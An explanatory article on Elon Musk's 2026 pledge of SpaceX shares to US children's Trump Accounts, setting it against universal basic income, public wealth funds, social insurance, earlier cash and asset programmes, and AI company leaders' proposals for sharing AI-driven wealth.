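# Musk's SpaceX share pledge to American children and the debate over universal basic income in the age of AI

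## The pledge and the ideas it was compared with

On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket and artificial intelligence (AI) company SpaceX, promised one SpaceX share to every child in the United States. A day earlier the AI company Anthropic had said it would put 5% of its shares into a "public benefit" fund, according to ABC News' *Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company* (2026). Lin's *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (2026) reported that in late November SpaceX added a second share per child and Musk said he would give another one every year. People connected the gift with universal income because many expect AI to take jobs, and because Musk has argued for a "universal high income", his term for a future in which AI and robots make everyone well off. For example, the French commentator Denis Jacquet presented the doubled gift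 as preparation for life after work in *Elon Musk double sa promesse de dons d'actions Space X* (2026).

This talk reflects a worry about wages, which give most households their purchasing power. If AI lets a few companies produce more with fewer workers, total output can grow while many people lose the means to buy it, and businesses then lose customers too. Mureithi (2026) made this argument in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity, and cited the futurist Martin Ford, who holds that some other mechanism would then have to carry purchasing power to consumers. A regular cash payment is one candidate. Mureithi also warned that technology companies might favour such a payment because it would win public acceptance of automation while leaving ownership in a few hands. Musk's gift transfers ownership,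 so it addresses concentrated ownership more directly than lost wages, though how far it addresses either depends on what kind of gift it is.

### Basic income, share gifts, public wealth funds and social insurance

Four arrangements come up repeatedly in the debate. They differ in who pays, who receives the money, how often it comes and whether recipients have a legal right to it.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who receives | Once or regularly | Legal right |
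|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income (UBI) | The state, from taxes or other public revenue | Everyone, as individuals | Regularly, for example every month | Yes, once a law creates the payment |
| Share gift | A company or a private shareholder | Whomever the giver chooses | Once, unless the giver repeats it | Generally none to a promised gift; ownership after the transfer |
| Public wealth fund | The state, from the returns on assets it owns | All citizens or residents, through dividends or public services | Regularly, if the fund pays a dividend | Only if the law provides for a dividend |
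| Social insurance | The state, largely from contributions by workers and employers | People who lose work, fall ill or grow old and meet the conditions | Regularly, while the need or entitlement lasts | Yes |

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a means test (a check on income or savings) or a work requirement. This closely follows the definition in BIEN's *About basic income*, which most advocates use. BIEN excludes one-off grants because the payment has to recur, and food, services and vouchers because recipients should decide what to buy. The money goes to individuals, not households. BIEN takes no position on the amount, the source of the money or how far a government should cut other benefits at the same time.

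Outside that definition, people use the term loosely. The International Monetary Fund (2018) found no agreed meaning in research or policy debate, and noted that experiments under the name included cash for a selected group of unemployed people in Finland and 12 years of payments to adults in Kenya. Stanford's *What is Basic Income?* uses "guaranteed income" for regular, unconditional cash that goes only to selected residents. The IMF also asked whether a basic income would replace other social protection or add to it, which can matter more than the monthly sum. A disabled person who receives $1,500 a month in benefits would be $1,000 a month better off if a $1,000 UBI were added to those benefits, but $500 a month worse off if it replaced them.

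Musk's gift meets part of BIEN's definition because it goes to individuals and has no means test. But it consists of shares rather than cash, excludes adults, and recurs only if Musk keeps his promise of a share every year.

A share gift transfers company stock to individuals at no cost to them. The giver decides the size, the date and the recipients. American courts generally do not enforce a promise to make a gift, with exceptions such as when someone has relied on the promise and been harmed as a result. SpaceX (2026) described its own part of the plan as "intended future contributions" that depend, among other things, on approvals from government and third parties. A child therefore has no evident claim on SpaceX or Musk if the shares never come. Once a child receives a share, the child owns it, and the giver cannot take it back just because they change their mind.

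Governments could also give each citizen assets, such as a stake in an index fund or in AI companies, and people would live off the dividends. Phil Trammell and Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, call this "universal basic capital" in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026). They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI and robotics that could do the work people now do. The main argument for giving people assets instead of cash is that it would leave them with more power. A UBI lasts only as long as the state keeps paying it, and citizens whose labour has lost its value may have little leverage over the state. Shareholders can vote and collect dividends without going through an official, even if the company moves abroad.

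Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because developed countries already make large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour employers do not value highly. They are less confident about private generosity. They imagine a society in which the owners of robots make a yearly transfer to everyone else because each owner expects it of the others, and point out that a shock, or a renegotiation among the rich, could end the custom. In June 2026, four months before Musk's pledge, they wrote that they knew of no one who proposed relying on it. Musk's gift has the form of universal basic capital, since children would own shares, but it is funded by philanthropy.

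A public wealth fund, which economists more often call a sovereign wealth fund, is a state-owned investment fund that holds assets for all citizens and may pay them a dividend. Alaska's fund pays one, while Norway's helps to finance public services instead. Citizens in either place have no personal holding to sell, and the state votes the fund's shares. Governments can fill such a fund in several ways. The basic-income campaigner Scott Santens describes one, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock, and place the shares in a fund that pays dividends to all. Despite its similar name, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is not a public wealth fund, because it is an entity within the company and the state does not own it.

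Social insurance means state benefits that people receive by legal right when they lose work, fall ill or grow old. In the United States the main examples are Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits, and unemployment insurance. Payroll taxes finance most of the cost. Anyone who meets the conditions can claim these benefits and appeal if refused. However, the US Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no accrued property right in future Social Security benefits, so Congress may change them. A retired person's claim is far more secure than that of a child waiting for a promised share, but less secure than money in the bank.

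Insurance also concentrates money on fewer people than a basic income does. Suppose a government has $1,000 for each adult in the country. A basic income would pay every adult $1,000. If one adult in 20 has lost a job, insurance could pay each of them $20,000. Payments can be this large only while few people need to claim at the same time. If AI put half of all adults out of work, the same money would provide $2,000 for each of them, and payroll taxes would bring in less because fewer people would be earning wages. This is one reason why people who expect very large job losses look to UBI or to the ownership of capital. "Welfare" in the wider debate also includes means-tested assistance, such as help with food for low-income families, which does not depend on past contributions.

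### A stock of wealth and a flow of income

Economists distinguish between a stock, an amount that exists at one moment (such as savings), and a flow, an amount that arrives over a period (such as wages). Company shares are one example of a stock in this wider sense. Someone who owns $1,000 of shares that yield 4% a year in dividends receives $40 a year, or $3.33 a month, and still owns the shares.

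A person would need $300,000 of shares with a 4% yield to receive $1,000 a month. Lin estimated that the two SpaceX shares promised to each child were worth about $255 in total in late November. At a 4% yield, they would bring in about $10 a year. That yield is a generous assumption, since dividends on broad American share funds have been well below 4% in recent years. A company can also choose to pay no dividend, in which case owners get money from their shares only by selling them.

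An owner who sold the $1,000 of shares and spent the money evenly over a year would have about $83 a month, with nothing left afterwards. An owner who kept the shares and reinvested each dividend would have about $2,030 after 18 years if the share price did not change, and the yearly dividend would have grown from $40 to $81. So a holding of this size can help a young adult with a single large expense, such as a deposit on a flat, but it cannot pay the rent every month.

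The value of shares also moves with the market. SpaceX closed at $146.03 on the last trading day before Musk's October pledge and at $127.44 on the day in November when the company joined in, a fall of 13% in under six weeks. A pension or basic income paid in dollars does not shrink when one company's share price falls, although inflation can reduce its value. In return for taking that risk, shareholders may gain, and they would share in the profits if AI made the company much richer.

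People can also turn a flow of payments into a stock by borrowing a lump sum against future payments. Trammell and Ho note that a government with a UBI might forbid such borrowing, as American law does for Social Security, to keep people from leaving themselves poor later.

### Trump Accounts

Musk and SpaceX plan to deliver the shares through Trump Accounts, tax-advantaged investment accounts for American children. Congress created the accounts in the tax and spending law of 2025, and they opened to deposits on 4 July 2026. They are a type of individual retirement account (IRA), the standard American way to save privately for retirement. The account is in the child's name, and a parent or guardian acts as custodian until the child is 18, according to *Trump Accounts*, a US government guide for investors.

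Children can have an account, regardless of family income, if they have a valid Social Security number and will still be under 18 at the end of the calendar year in which the account begins. At first parents had to sign their children up, and Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Trump cheers Gwynne Shotwell* that more than 6 million children had joined by early July. The Treasury then enrolled the rest automatically. On 1 October it reported in *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026) that this had added over 60 million children, bringing the total to nearly 70 million.

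Most of those accounts were created without any action by the family. A parent or guardian still has to claim the account through an official app, with proof of identity, before managing it or letting relatives, friends and employers pay in.

The federal government makes a one-time deposit of $1,000 for each US citizen born from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2028. According to the IRS guide *Trump Accounts*, a parent must request the deposit even if the Treasury opened the account. The $1,000 is the closest thing in American law to universal basic capital, because it is invested public money to which every child in the group has a statutory claim. A child born on 31 December 2024 may have an account but gets no federal deposit.

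Parents, relatives and friends can together pay in up to $5,000 a year. An employer can contribute up to $2,500 a year for a worker or a worker's child, which counts towards the same $5,000 limit, and the worker owes no income tax on it, as the IRS (2025) explained when it published the first guidance. Charities and some public authorities can give to a whole class of children, and under IRS rules those gifts, like the federal $1,000, do not count towards the yearly limit.

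Before SpaceX's pledge, the largest such donation was the $6.25 billion pledged by the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife Susan. Their gift provides $250 each to 25 million children aged 10 and under who were born too early for the federal deposit and live in ZIP codes where the median income is below $150,000. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, and her husband chose to give to children aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas. The $1,000 federal deposit, by contrast, is open to families of any income.

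Ordinary deposits go into low-cost funds that track the S&P 500 or another broad index of American shares. Treasury rules of September 2026 allowed the accounts to receive gifts of a single company's stock. The child generally cannot withdraw anything before 1 January of the year the child turns 18. From then on, most of the rules for a traditional IRA apply, and these discourage early spending. The owner pays income tax on withdrawals of untaxed money and, before age 59½, usually a 10% penalty on them too. Exceptions to the penalty include higher education and a first home.

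Most children's accounts still hold small sums. Tronco (2026), in *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*, reported an inflow of $4.5 billion from July to mid-October, and by late November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the total at more than $9 billion. Spread evenly over 70 million accounts, $9 billion is about $130 a child.

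## What earlier dividends, cash trials and children's accounts showed

Musk's plan combines things that governments and charities have tried separately. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Russia and Czechoslovakia gave citizens claims on company shares in the 1990s, and Britain put money into an account for every child born between September 2002 and early January 2011. More recently, the American research organisation OpenResearch studied 1,000 people who received $1,000 a month for three years. These programmes show how people respond to modest regular payments, and what becomes of shares and accounts people receive without asking for them, but none was a test of mass job loss.

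### Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend

Companies that pump oil on Alaska's state land pay the state a royalty. A constitutional amendment that voters approved in 1976 requires the state to put at least a quarter of these royalties and similar mineral income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds, property and other assets. The legislature can spend the fund's investment earnings but not its principal. Current law lets it draw 5% of the fund's average value over recent years, which it divides between the state budget and the dividend. The dividend therefore depends more on financial markets than on the oil price, although a good year for oil gives the state more money to pay out.

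Every resident, including children, receives the same dividend, whatever their income or job, once they have lived in Alaska for at least a full calendar year. Fortune (2025) described a mother who planned to pay a $2,600 bill with her dividend and her two sons'. Other families spend the money on car tyres or a winter holiday, while some rely on it for groceries and fuel, which can be very expensive in Alaska. The dividend therefore meets most of BIEN's definition of a basic income, though it is much too small to live on.

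A formula in Alaska law links the dividend to the fund's average earnings over five years. The state followed it until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's payment. Since 2017 the legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The 2024 payment of $1,702 included an energy rebate from surplus oil revenue. For 2025, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 and lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest in the state's history when adjusted for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). This year's dividend is $1,200, including $200 in energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The journalist Sabbatini attributed the extra $200 to oil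 prices rising far above the state's forecast because of the Iran war.

Even these modest payments require a very large fund. Fortune put the fund's value at $83 billion in 2025, and the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025) reported more than 600,000 eligible people. That is roughly $138,000 of public assets per eligible person, compared with about $255 for the two SpaceX shares promised to each child. The $1,000 dividend was about 0.7% of the $138,000. It could have been higher if the state had not also spent the fund's earnings on public services, but even a 5% draw on $138,000 is only $6,900 a year.

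The main study of how the dividend affects work is Jones and Marinescu's *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Since everyone in Alaska receives the money, they could not compare recipients with non-recipients in the same state, so they used a method called synthetic control. They took a weighted average of other states, with the weights chosen so that its employment closely matched Alaska's before the dividend began. Any gap that opens between Alaska and this weighted average after 1982 is an estimate of the dividend's effect. The data came from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that the US government uses to measure unemployment.

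Jones and Marinescu found no effect on the share of people with a job. The share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points, a 17% increase. They suggest that some people work less when they have more money, but that this is offset by residents spending their dividends locally, which leads shops and restaurants to need more staff. Consistent with this explanation, employment responded more positively in industries that serve local customers than in those that sell outside the state.

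Advocates often cite this result. For example, Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, summarised an article that used Alaska as evidence against the view that unconditional payments discourage work. The evidence is good for payments of Alaska's size. Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*, put the typical payment at about $2,000 per person, or $3,900 per household. Few people could leave a job on that, so the study cannot show what they would do with an income large enough to live on. Alaska's payments are also funded by oil and investments, not by taxes on residents. A tax-funded national UBI would reduce some households' spending power while increasing that of others, so it could boost local demand less.

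Alaska's experience is relevant to a gift of company shares mainly as evidence about durability. The dividend has survived for more than four decades, through oil crashes and changes of government, and children born in Alaska today will have a claim to it as long as the law remains. But residents lose the dividend if they move away for good, and the legislature can cut the payment in any year. No legislature could cut a child's holding of SpaceX shares to balance a budget, but its value would depend on one company, whereas Alaska's fund spreads its money across thousands of investments.

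### Voucher privatisation in Russia and Czechoslovakia

In October 1992 the Russian government began offering every citizen, including children, a privatisation voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles. More than 140 million people collected one. They could exchange it for shares at auctions of state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it. High inflation soon made the face value meaningless, and vouchers often sold for the equivalent of $5 to $20. Many people needed the cash and sold to dealers, or to managers who wanted control of the companies they ran. By the time the programme ended in mid-1994, the state had privatised roughly 15,000 medium-sized and large companies, but managers and employees held the majority of shares in most of them because the rules had favoured insiders. Many of the voucher funds later collapsed or disappeared with their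 investors' money. The famous transfers of oil and metals companies to a few bankers came later, through a separate scheme called "loans for shares".

Czechoslovakia held its first round in 1992, and the Czech Republic held a second in 1993 and 1994. Adults paid about 1,000 crowns, roughly a week's wages, for a book of points with which they could bid for shares. They could legally sell the shares but not the points. Most people had no way to judge the companies on offer, and in the first round they entrusted about 70% of the points to investment funds. One group of funds, Harvard, attracted customers by promising ten times their money after a year. Regulation was weak, and some managers stripped assets out of the funds and companies they controlled, which Czechs called "tunnelling". In both countries, giving shares to everyone did not keep ownership widely spread or give small holders any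 power over managers. SpaceX's gift avoids some of these dangers because the company's shares are already publicly traded and the donated ones come with a restriction on selling. But a child with two shares would have practically no influence over how SpaceX is run. The voucher programmes are also a poor guide to what the shares might earn, since they involved thousands of former state companies in economies that were collapsing or changing very quickly.

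### Britain's Child Trust Fund

Britain's Child Trust Fund is the most similar of the four precedents to Trump Accounts. The government launched it in 2005 for children born on or after 1 September 2002, and gave each child a voucher for a tax-free savings or investment account. Nobody could normally withdraw the money before the child turned 18. The state usually paid in £250 at the start, and more for children in lower-income families. A second payment was due at age seven, also larger for poorer children, according to the tax guide Ross Martin. Relatives and friends could add money too.

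If parents did not use the voucher to open an account, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, opened one for the child. According to the Public Accounts Committee of the UK Parliament, parents and guardians opened 72% of the accounts and HMRC opened the other 28%. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023) reports 6.3 million accounts and £2.0 billion of state deposits, which works out at about £317 per child.

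In 2010 a new British government announced that it would close the Child Trust Fund to new children. It reduced its payments that August and stopped them in January 2011, after little more than eight years of births. Most children in the scheme were still under seven, so they never got the second deposit. The scheme ended even though a law had created it, and Musk's promise of another SpaceX share every year has no law behind it. However, the government did not take back the money it had already paid in, and the existing accounts stayed open.

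Equal deposits for every child can lead to very unequal accounts at 18, because an account's value depends heavily on the family. HMRC's *Commentary for Annual savings statistics* (2025) gives an average of £3,203 for mature accounts that young people claimed, or that providers moved automatically into an adult savings account, in the year to April 2025. Unclaimed mature accounts held £1,980 on average. A single deposit of £250 would have to grow by about 15% a year for 18 years to reach £3,203, far more than an ordinary share fund would be likely to earn. At 5% a year it would reach only about £600. Families' own deposits probably explain much of the difference, and better-off families can more easily afford to make them.

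Many young adults have not claimed the money in their Child Trust Funds. *How to find a Child Trust Fund* (Yurday, 2026) reports the latest HMRC figures, which show that about 3,784,000 accounts had matured by April 2026 and about 827,000 of them, or 22%, were still unclaimed. These held £2,310 on average, about £1.9 billion in total. A year earlier, about 758,000 were unclaimed, or 25% of the accounts that had matured by then. The number keeps rising because more children turn 18 every month, and will until January 2029, but the proportion has fallen as older account holders have found their money. In 2023 the Public Accounts Committee estimated that 42% of those aged 18 to 20 had not claimed.

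Some owners know about their account and choose to leave the money invested, while others have forgotten it or cannot find out who holds it, according to HM Treasury's *Government steps up drive to reconnect young people* (2026). Families move house, and providers merge or leave the business. The National Audit Office counted 55 providers in 2023, down from 74 in 2011, and estimated that together they could be earning up to £100 million a year in charges. HMRC has a free online tool that tells people which provider holds their account. Even so, Yurday cites a warning from the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator, that some people have paid a tracing company £400 to find theirs.

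The scheme's designers also overlooked some disabled children. Banks could not release money to an 18-year-old who lacked the mental capacity to manage it, so parents had to apply to a court, which could be slow and expensive. The Ministry of Justice's *Child Trust Fund injustice to end under Government plans* (2026) estimated that this problem affects between 63,000 and 126,000 young adults. In November 2026, six years after the first accounts matured, the government promised a law that would let families apply directly to the provider instead of a court.

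These problems could be larger in the United States. Most British parents opened the account themselves, whereas the US Treasury opened the great majority of Trump Accounts automatically. A child whose parents never claim the account could turn 18 without knowing that it contains SpaceX shares. However, a new donation every year would remind families about the account, and the American accounts have one official app, while the British scheme had dozens of providers.

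Britain has much less evidence on whether such an account changes a young person's life. In 2023 the National Audit Office recommended that HMRC re-evaluate the scheme's effect on young people's savings, and the official statistics do not record what people bought with the money. The average balances also cannot predict what a few SpaceX shares will be worth. Child Trust Funds that held shares usually spread them across many companies, and managers of the standard type of account moved the money into safer assets as the child approached 18. With a single stock, two children who turn 18 a few months apart could receive very different amounts.

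### OpenResearch's trial of $1,000 a month

The last precedent was a trial of cash for adults instead of assets for children. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported the trial because he thought some form of basic income might become necessary as AI replaced workers, though his view of cash payments later changed. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Public research grants helped pay for the study itself.

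Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) reported the results for work and income in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, and revised them in January 2026. Two charities enrolled 3,000 people in and around Dallas and Chicago, including in some rural counties. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty line. Their household income averaged $29,900 a year, and 58% of participants had a job. The charities excluded people who received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because the payments could have made them ineligible for that support.

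Most people joined after receiving a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month, so they did not sign up expecting $1,000. A random draw then selected 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, while the other 2,000, the control group, received $50. Because the draw was random, later differences between the groups are good evidence of the larger payment's effects. The small payment gave the control group a reason to stay in touch, and 96% of all participants answered the final main survey. Vivalt and colleagues combined the surveys with employers' wage reports and diaries in which participants recorded their day on a phone app.

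Compared with the control group, people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less, were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market, and had about $1,800 a year less income, not counting the payments. Wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly at the time, so the income gap was largely due to slower growth. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Vivalt and colleagues call the effect moderate, at 5% to 6% of the control group's hours and income, but it grew over the three years. The first version of the paper, from July 2024, reported a fall in participation of only 2 points. It also reported a reduction of 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week, the same figure Mureithi gave in November 2026.

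The $1,000 group received $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year. Other household income fell by about 28 cents for each extra dollar, so a household was better off by roughly $8,200 a year. The rest replaced income it gave up by working less.

The trial gave little support to the argument, often made by supporters of basic income, that people would use this freedom to study, care for relatives, start a business or hold out for a better job. Participants spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or looking for work. Participants without a job stayed out of work 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months, but they did not end up in better jobs. Participants were more interested in starting a business but not measurably more likely to start one. There was no clear effect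 on education overall, although the estimates were larger for younger participants.

Mureithi notes that food, housing and transport made up more than half of the increase in spending. Participants also spent more on durable goods and education, but saved little on balance. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but this improvement disappeared in the second and third. They still benefited from the payments, because they could afford more and chose to work a little less. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that a public programme of this kind would give recipients close to a dollar of benefit for each dollar it cost the government, because tax revenue would fall only slightly.

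The trial has limits that matter for the AI debate. Employers were hiring, and most participants who worked less did so by choice. If AI removed many jobs, people might have no work to cut back on, and $1,000 a month would have to cover needs that wages covered before. Everyone in the trial also knew that the payments would end after three years, so few could safely leave a career. The 1,000 recipients lived among millions of other residents, so their spending was too small to noticeably raise demand for local workers, as Jones and Marinescu think dividend spending did in Alaska. A permanent payment to everyone could have larger or smaller effects on work than the trial found.

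The difference in scale matters more for the SpaceX gift than any of these limits. The two promised shares were worth about as much as a participant received every eight days. A closer comparison is an experiment by Jaroszewicz and colleagues that gave some Americans a single payment of $500 or $2,000 during the pandemic. According to Vivalt and colleagues' review of earlier work, it found a small fall in earned income and no effect on employment. Those recipients could spend the money at once, whereas a Trump Account locks the shares away for most of childhood, so there is little reason to expect the shares to change how much parents work. Since participants in the larger trial saved so little, the lock on withdrawals may be what preserves the gift until adulthood, but it also prevents a parent who loses a job from using the shares to pay the rent.

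## How AI company leaders came to propose public income and ownership

Altman was already looking beyond cash payments when the first results of the OpenResearch trial appeared in July 2024. By September 2026 the heads of three AI companies had different proposals for how people would live if AI took their jobs. Musk wanted the federal government to send everyone cheques. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted to help workers keep or change jobs first, and to pay a tax-funded income if the job losses became permanent. Altman came to favour a public fund that would own shares for all citizens. Under all three proposals, the state would make the payments or own the fund.

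### Musk's universal high income

Musk was using the phrase "universal high income" by November 2023, when he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI would bring this instead of a basic income. He predicted that AI would be able to do everything, that people would have jobs only if they wanted them, and that there would be "no shortage of goods and services" (Fortune, 2023). In May 2024 he repeated the idea by video link at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, saying that probably none of us would have a job and that work would become more like a hobby.

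At first this was a forecast rather than a policy. In December 2025 Musk called the Dells' donation to Trump Accounts a nice gesture, but added that there would be no poverty in the future "and so no need to save money", a remark also quoted in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). Ten months later he promised to put shares into the same accounts. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he described AI and robotics as the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living. Fortune (2026) noted that he had said little about how the income would work.

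On 17 April 2026, Musk wrote on his social media platform X that a universal high income, paid through cheques from the federal government, was "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". The Washington Times (2026) reported that he also expected AI and robotics to produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply", so the cheques would not cause inflation.

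Musk argues that government cheques would replace the purchasing power people lose with their wages. Creating money normally pushes up prices because people have more to spend on the same quantity of goods. But the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* explained that prices should fall if output grows faster than the money supply.

Suppose an economy produces 100 loaves of bread a year and people have $100 to spend on them, so a loaf costs $1. If robots raise production to 200 loaves and the government hands out another $100, a loaf still costs $1 and people can eat twice as much. If production rises to only 120 loaves, the price goes up to $1.67.

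Paying about 340 million Americans $1,000 a month, which is not a high income, would cost roughly $4.1 trillion a year. The US money supply, on a common measure that includes cash and most bank deposits, is around $23 trillion, so paying for the cheques entirely with new money would increase it by about 18% in the first year. If people spent money as quickly as before, output would have to grow by a similar percentage to keep prices stable. The American economy usually grows by 2% or 3% a year. Musk expects extraordinary growth, but it would have to start no later than the cheques, and once it slowed, the government would need another source of money.

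Musk also did not say in the post who would give up purchasing power to people without jobs, and he mentioned neither a tax on AI companies nor the size of the cheques. If robots did the work, their owners would receive the revenue first. People would spend their cheques on the owners' products, and the government could then tax some of that money and pay it out again. Robots cannot produce more land in city centres, so rents there could rise while manufactured goods became cheaper. Economists warned that the plan could bankrupt governments and fail to prevent inflation, according to *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* (2026).

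### Amodei's sequence of support for workers

Amodei set out a more detailed plan in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He saw "a decent possibility" that AI would cause large and lasting job losses despite efforts to prevent them, and thought governments should try to slow these losses before replacing people's incomes. He called first for better data on AI's effects on employment, then for incentives to keep people in work, including tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs, training grants and wage insurance. He thought a significant part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support if demand for labour fell permanently. He suggested that measures such as UBI could be funded through "taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax", a tax on profits from selling assets such as shares.

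Wage insurance pays workers who lose a job and take another at lower pay. Someone who moved from a $70,000 job to a $50,000 one might receive half the difference, $10,000 a year, for two years. This makes it easier to start again in a new field instead of holding out for the old salary. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) cited American evidence that such schemes raise employment enough to pay for themselves, but also less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. It acknowledged that tax credits for keeping workers can prop up unproductive companies. Both measures work only if employers still want human workers at some wage.

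The framework ties the response to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, tax credits for retaining workers, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, and monthly payments to people who have used them up |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support for a large share of the workforce, with UBI, public wealth funds and new taxes among the options to study |

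Anthropic was least certain about the last of these situations and wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for it. The company was studying UBI as an option but had not promised to support it. If unemployment were about 10%, Anthropic said it would support government measures to slow the replacement of workers, provided they applied to every company, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals.

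New taxes matter in this plan because the United States taxes labour income more heavily than capital income. If the government collected 25% of wages and 15% of profits, a shift of $1 trillion from wages to profits would reduce its revenue by $100 billion a year, just as more people needed support. Fast growth could make up for this loss, and Amodei expected growth to create the tax base for shared prosperity. But Anthropic also considered the possibility that job losses would coincide with inflation or a fiscal crisis.

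Anthropic's proposed investment accounts come closest to what Musk later did. The company wanted to make the federal accounts for children permanent and extend them to adults, beginning with young people entering the workforce and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Owners could withdraw money for retraining or to move for a new job. Anthropic also wanted policymakers to allow new ways to fund the accounts, including with shares in AI companies. At the time, the children's accounts could hold only index funds, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summary page.

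Anthropic did not present the accounts as a replacement for income support, writing that they "cannot alone compensate for permanent job loss that happens soon", because savings need time to grow. At a return of 7% a year, a deposit of $1,000 takes about ten years to reach $2,000, so it would be little help to someone who loses a job in the second year. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also made a $200 million commitment, with few details at first.

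### Altman's move from cash to ownership

In 2021, long before he lost confidence in basic income, Altman proposed a national fund that would pay every adult partly in dollars and partly in company shares. A tax on land and a yearly tax of 2.5% on the market value of large companies would finance the fund. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* describes the company tax as "payable in shares transferred to the fund". After ten years, a company's original shareholders would have given up about 22% of the company. Altman estimated that within a decade the fund could pay each American adult about $13,500 a year.

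By May 2024 Sam Altman wondered whether people should receive access to AI itself. On the podcast *All-In* he suggested "Universal Basic Compute", which would give everyone a slice of the computing power that runs a future AI model. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quoted his explanation that people could use their slice, resell it or donate it, for example to research. The income from a slice would depend on the price of computing power. People could pay their rent by selling their slice to a business if computing power stayed scarce. If it became very cheap, the sale would no longer cover the rent, though the slice might still give them a tutor or a medical adviser.

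Altman then moved towards shares in the wealth that AI creates. In a 2025 interview with the comedian Theo Von, he said he used to be excited about UBI but would now want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", which he could feel part of and which would grow in value. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) recounts that he preferred "universal basic wealth" to a basic income, then objected to "basic" too and asked for "universal extreme wealth". In May 2026 he told *The Atlantic* that he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once had. He said that a fixed payment did not provide what people were going to need, and that he wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted by the newsletter writer Weeks.

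OpenAI had turned this preference into a policy proposal in April 2026, in its paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. The fund would buy shares in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The Next Web (2026) compared it with Alaska's Permanent Fund. Alaska had oil royalties to pay into its fund, but OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from.

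OpenAI proposed the fund alongside existing benefits, not as a substitute for them. The Decoder reported that the company wanted to keep Social Security and healthcare funded through higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich, on lasting corporate profits from AI and on automated labour. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, the critic Salvaggio (2026) regarded OpenAI's paper as marketing. On its web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to challenge them.

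In August OpenAI awarded $1 million in grants to 14 outside projects, which it listed in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One will compare employee ownership, pension funds and social wealth funds. Another will design "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when a whole occupation changes. The results are due in 2027.

### A government stake in AI companies

Altman had also been privately pitching a government stake to officials since early 2025. It became a public issue in June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his bill for a 50% stock tax on the largest AI companies. The bill would give the government voting shares and board seats. Tom's Hardware reported that Sanders's office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. That is about $20,600 of assets per person, so the fund would have to pay out nearly 5% of its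 value each year.

President Trump took up a milder version three days after Sanders announced the bill. He told reporters that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the public, making it a partner in the AI revolution. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, explained that companies would donate these stakes voluntarily to the federal government, and that people in the industry expected stakes of 1% to 5%. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told Nolan that neither Trump nor Sanders had settled how the money would reach households. Trump's version also left open whether the government would vote its shares.

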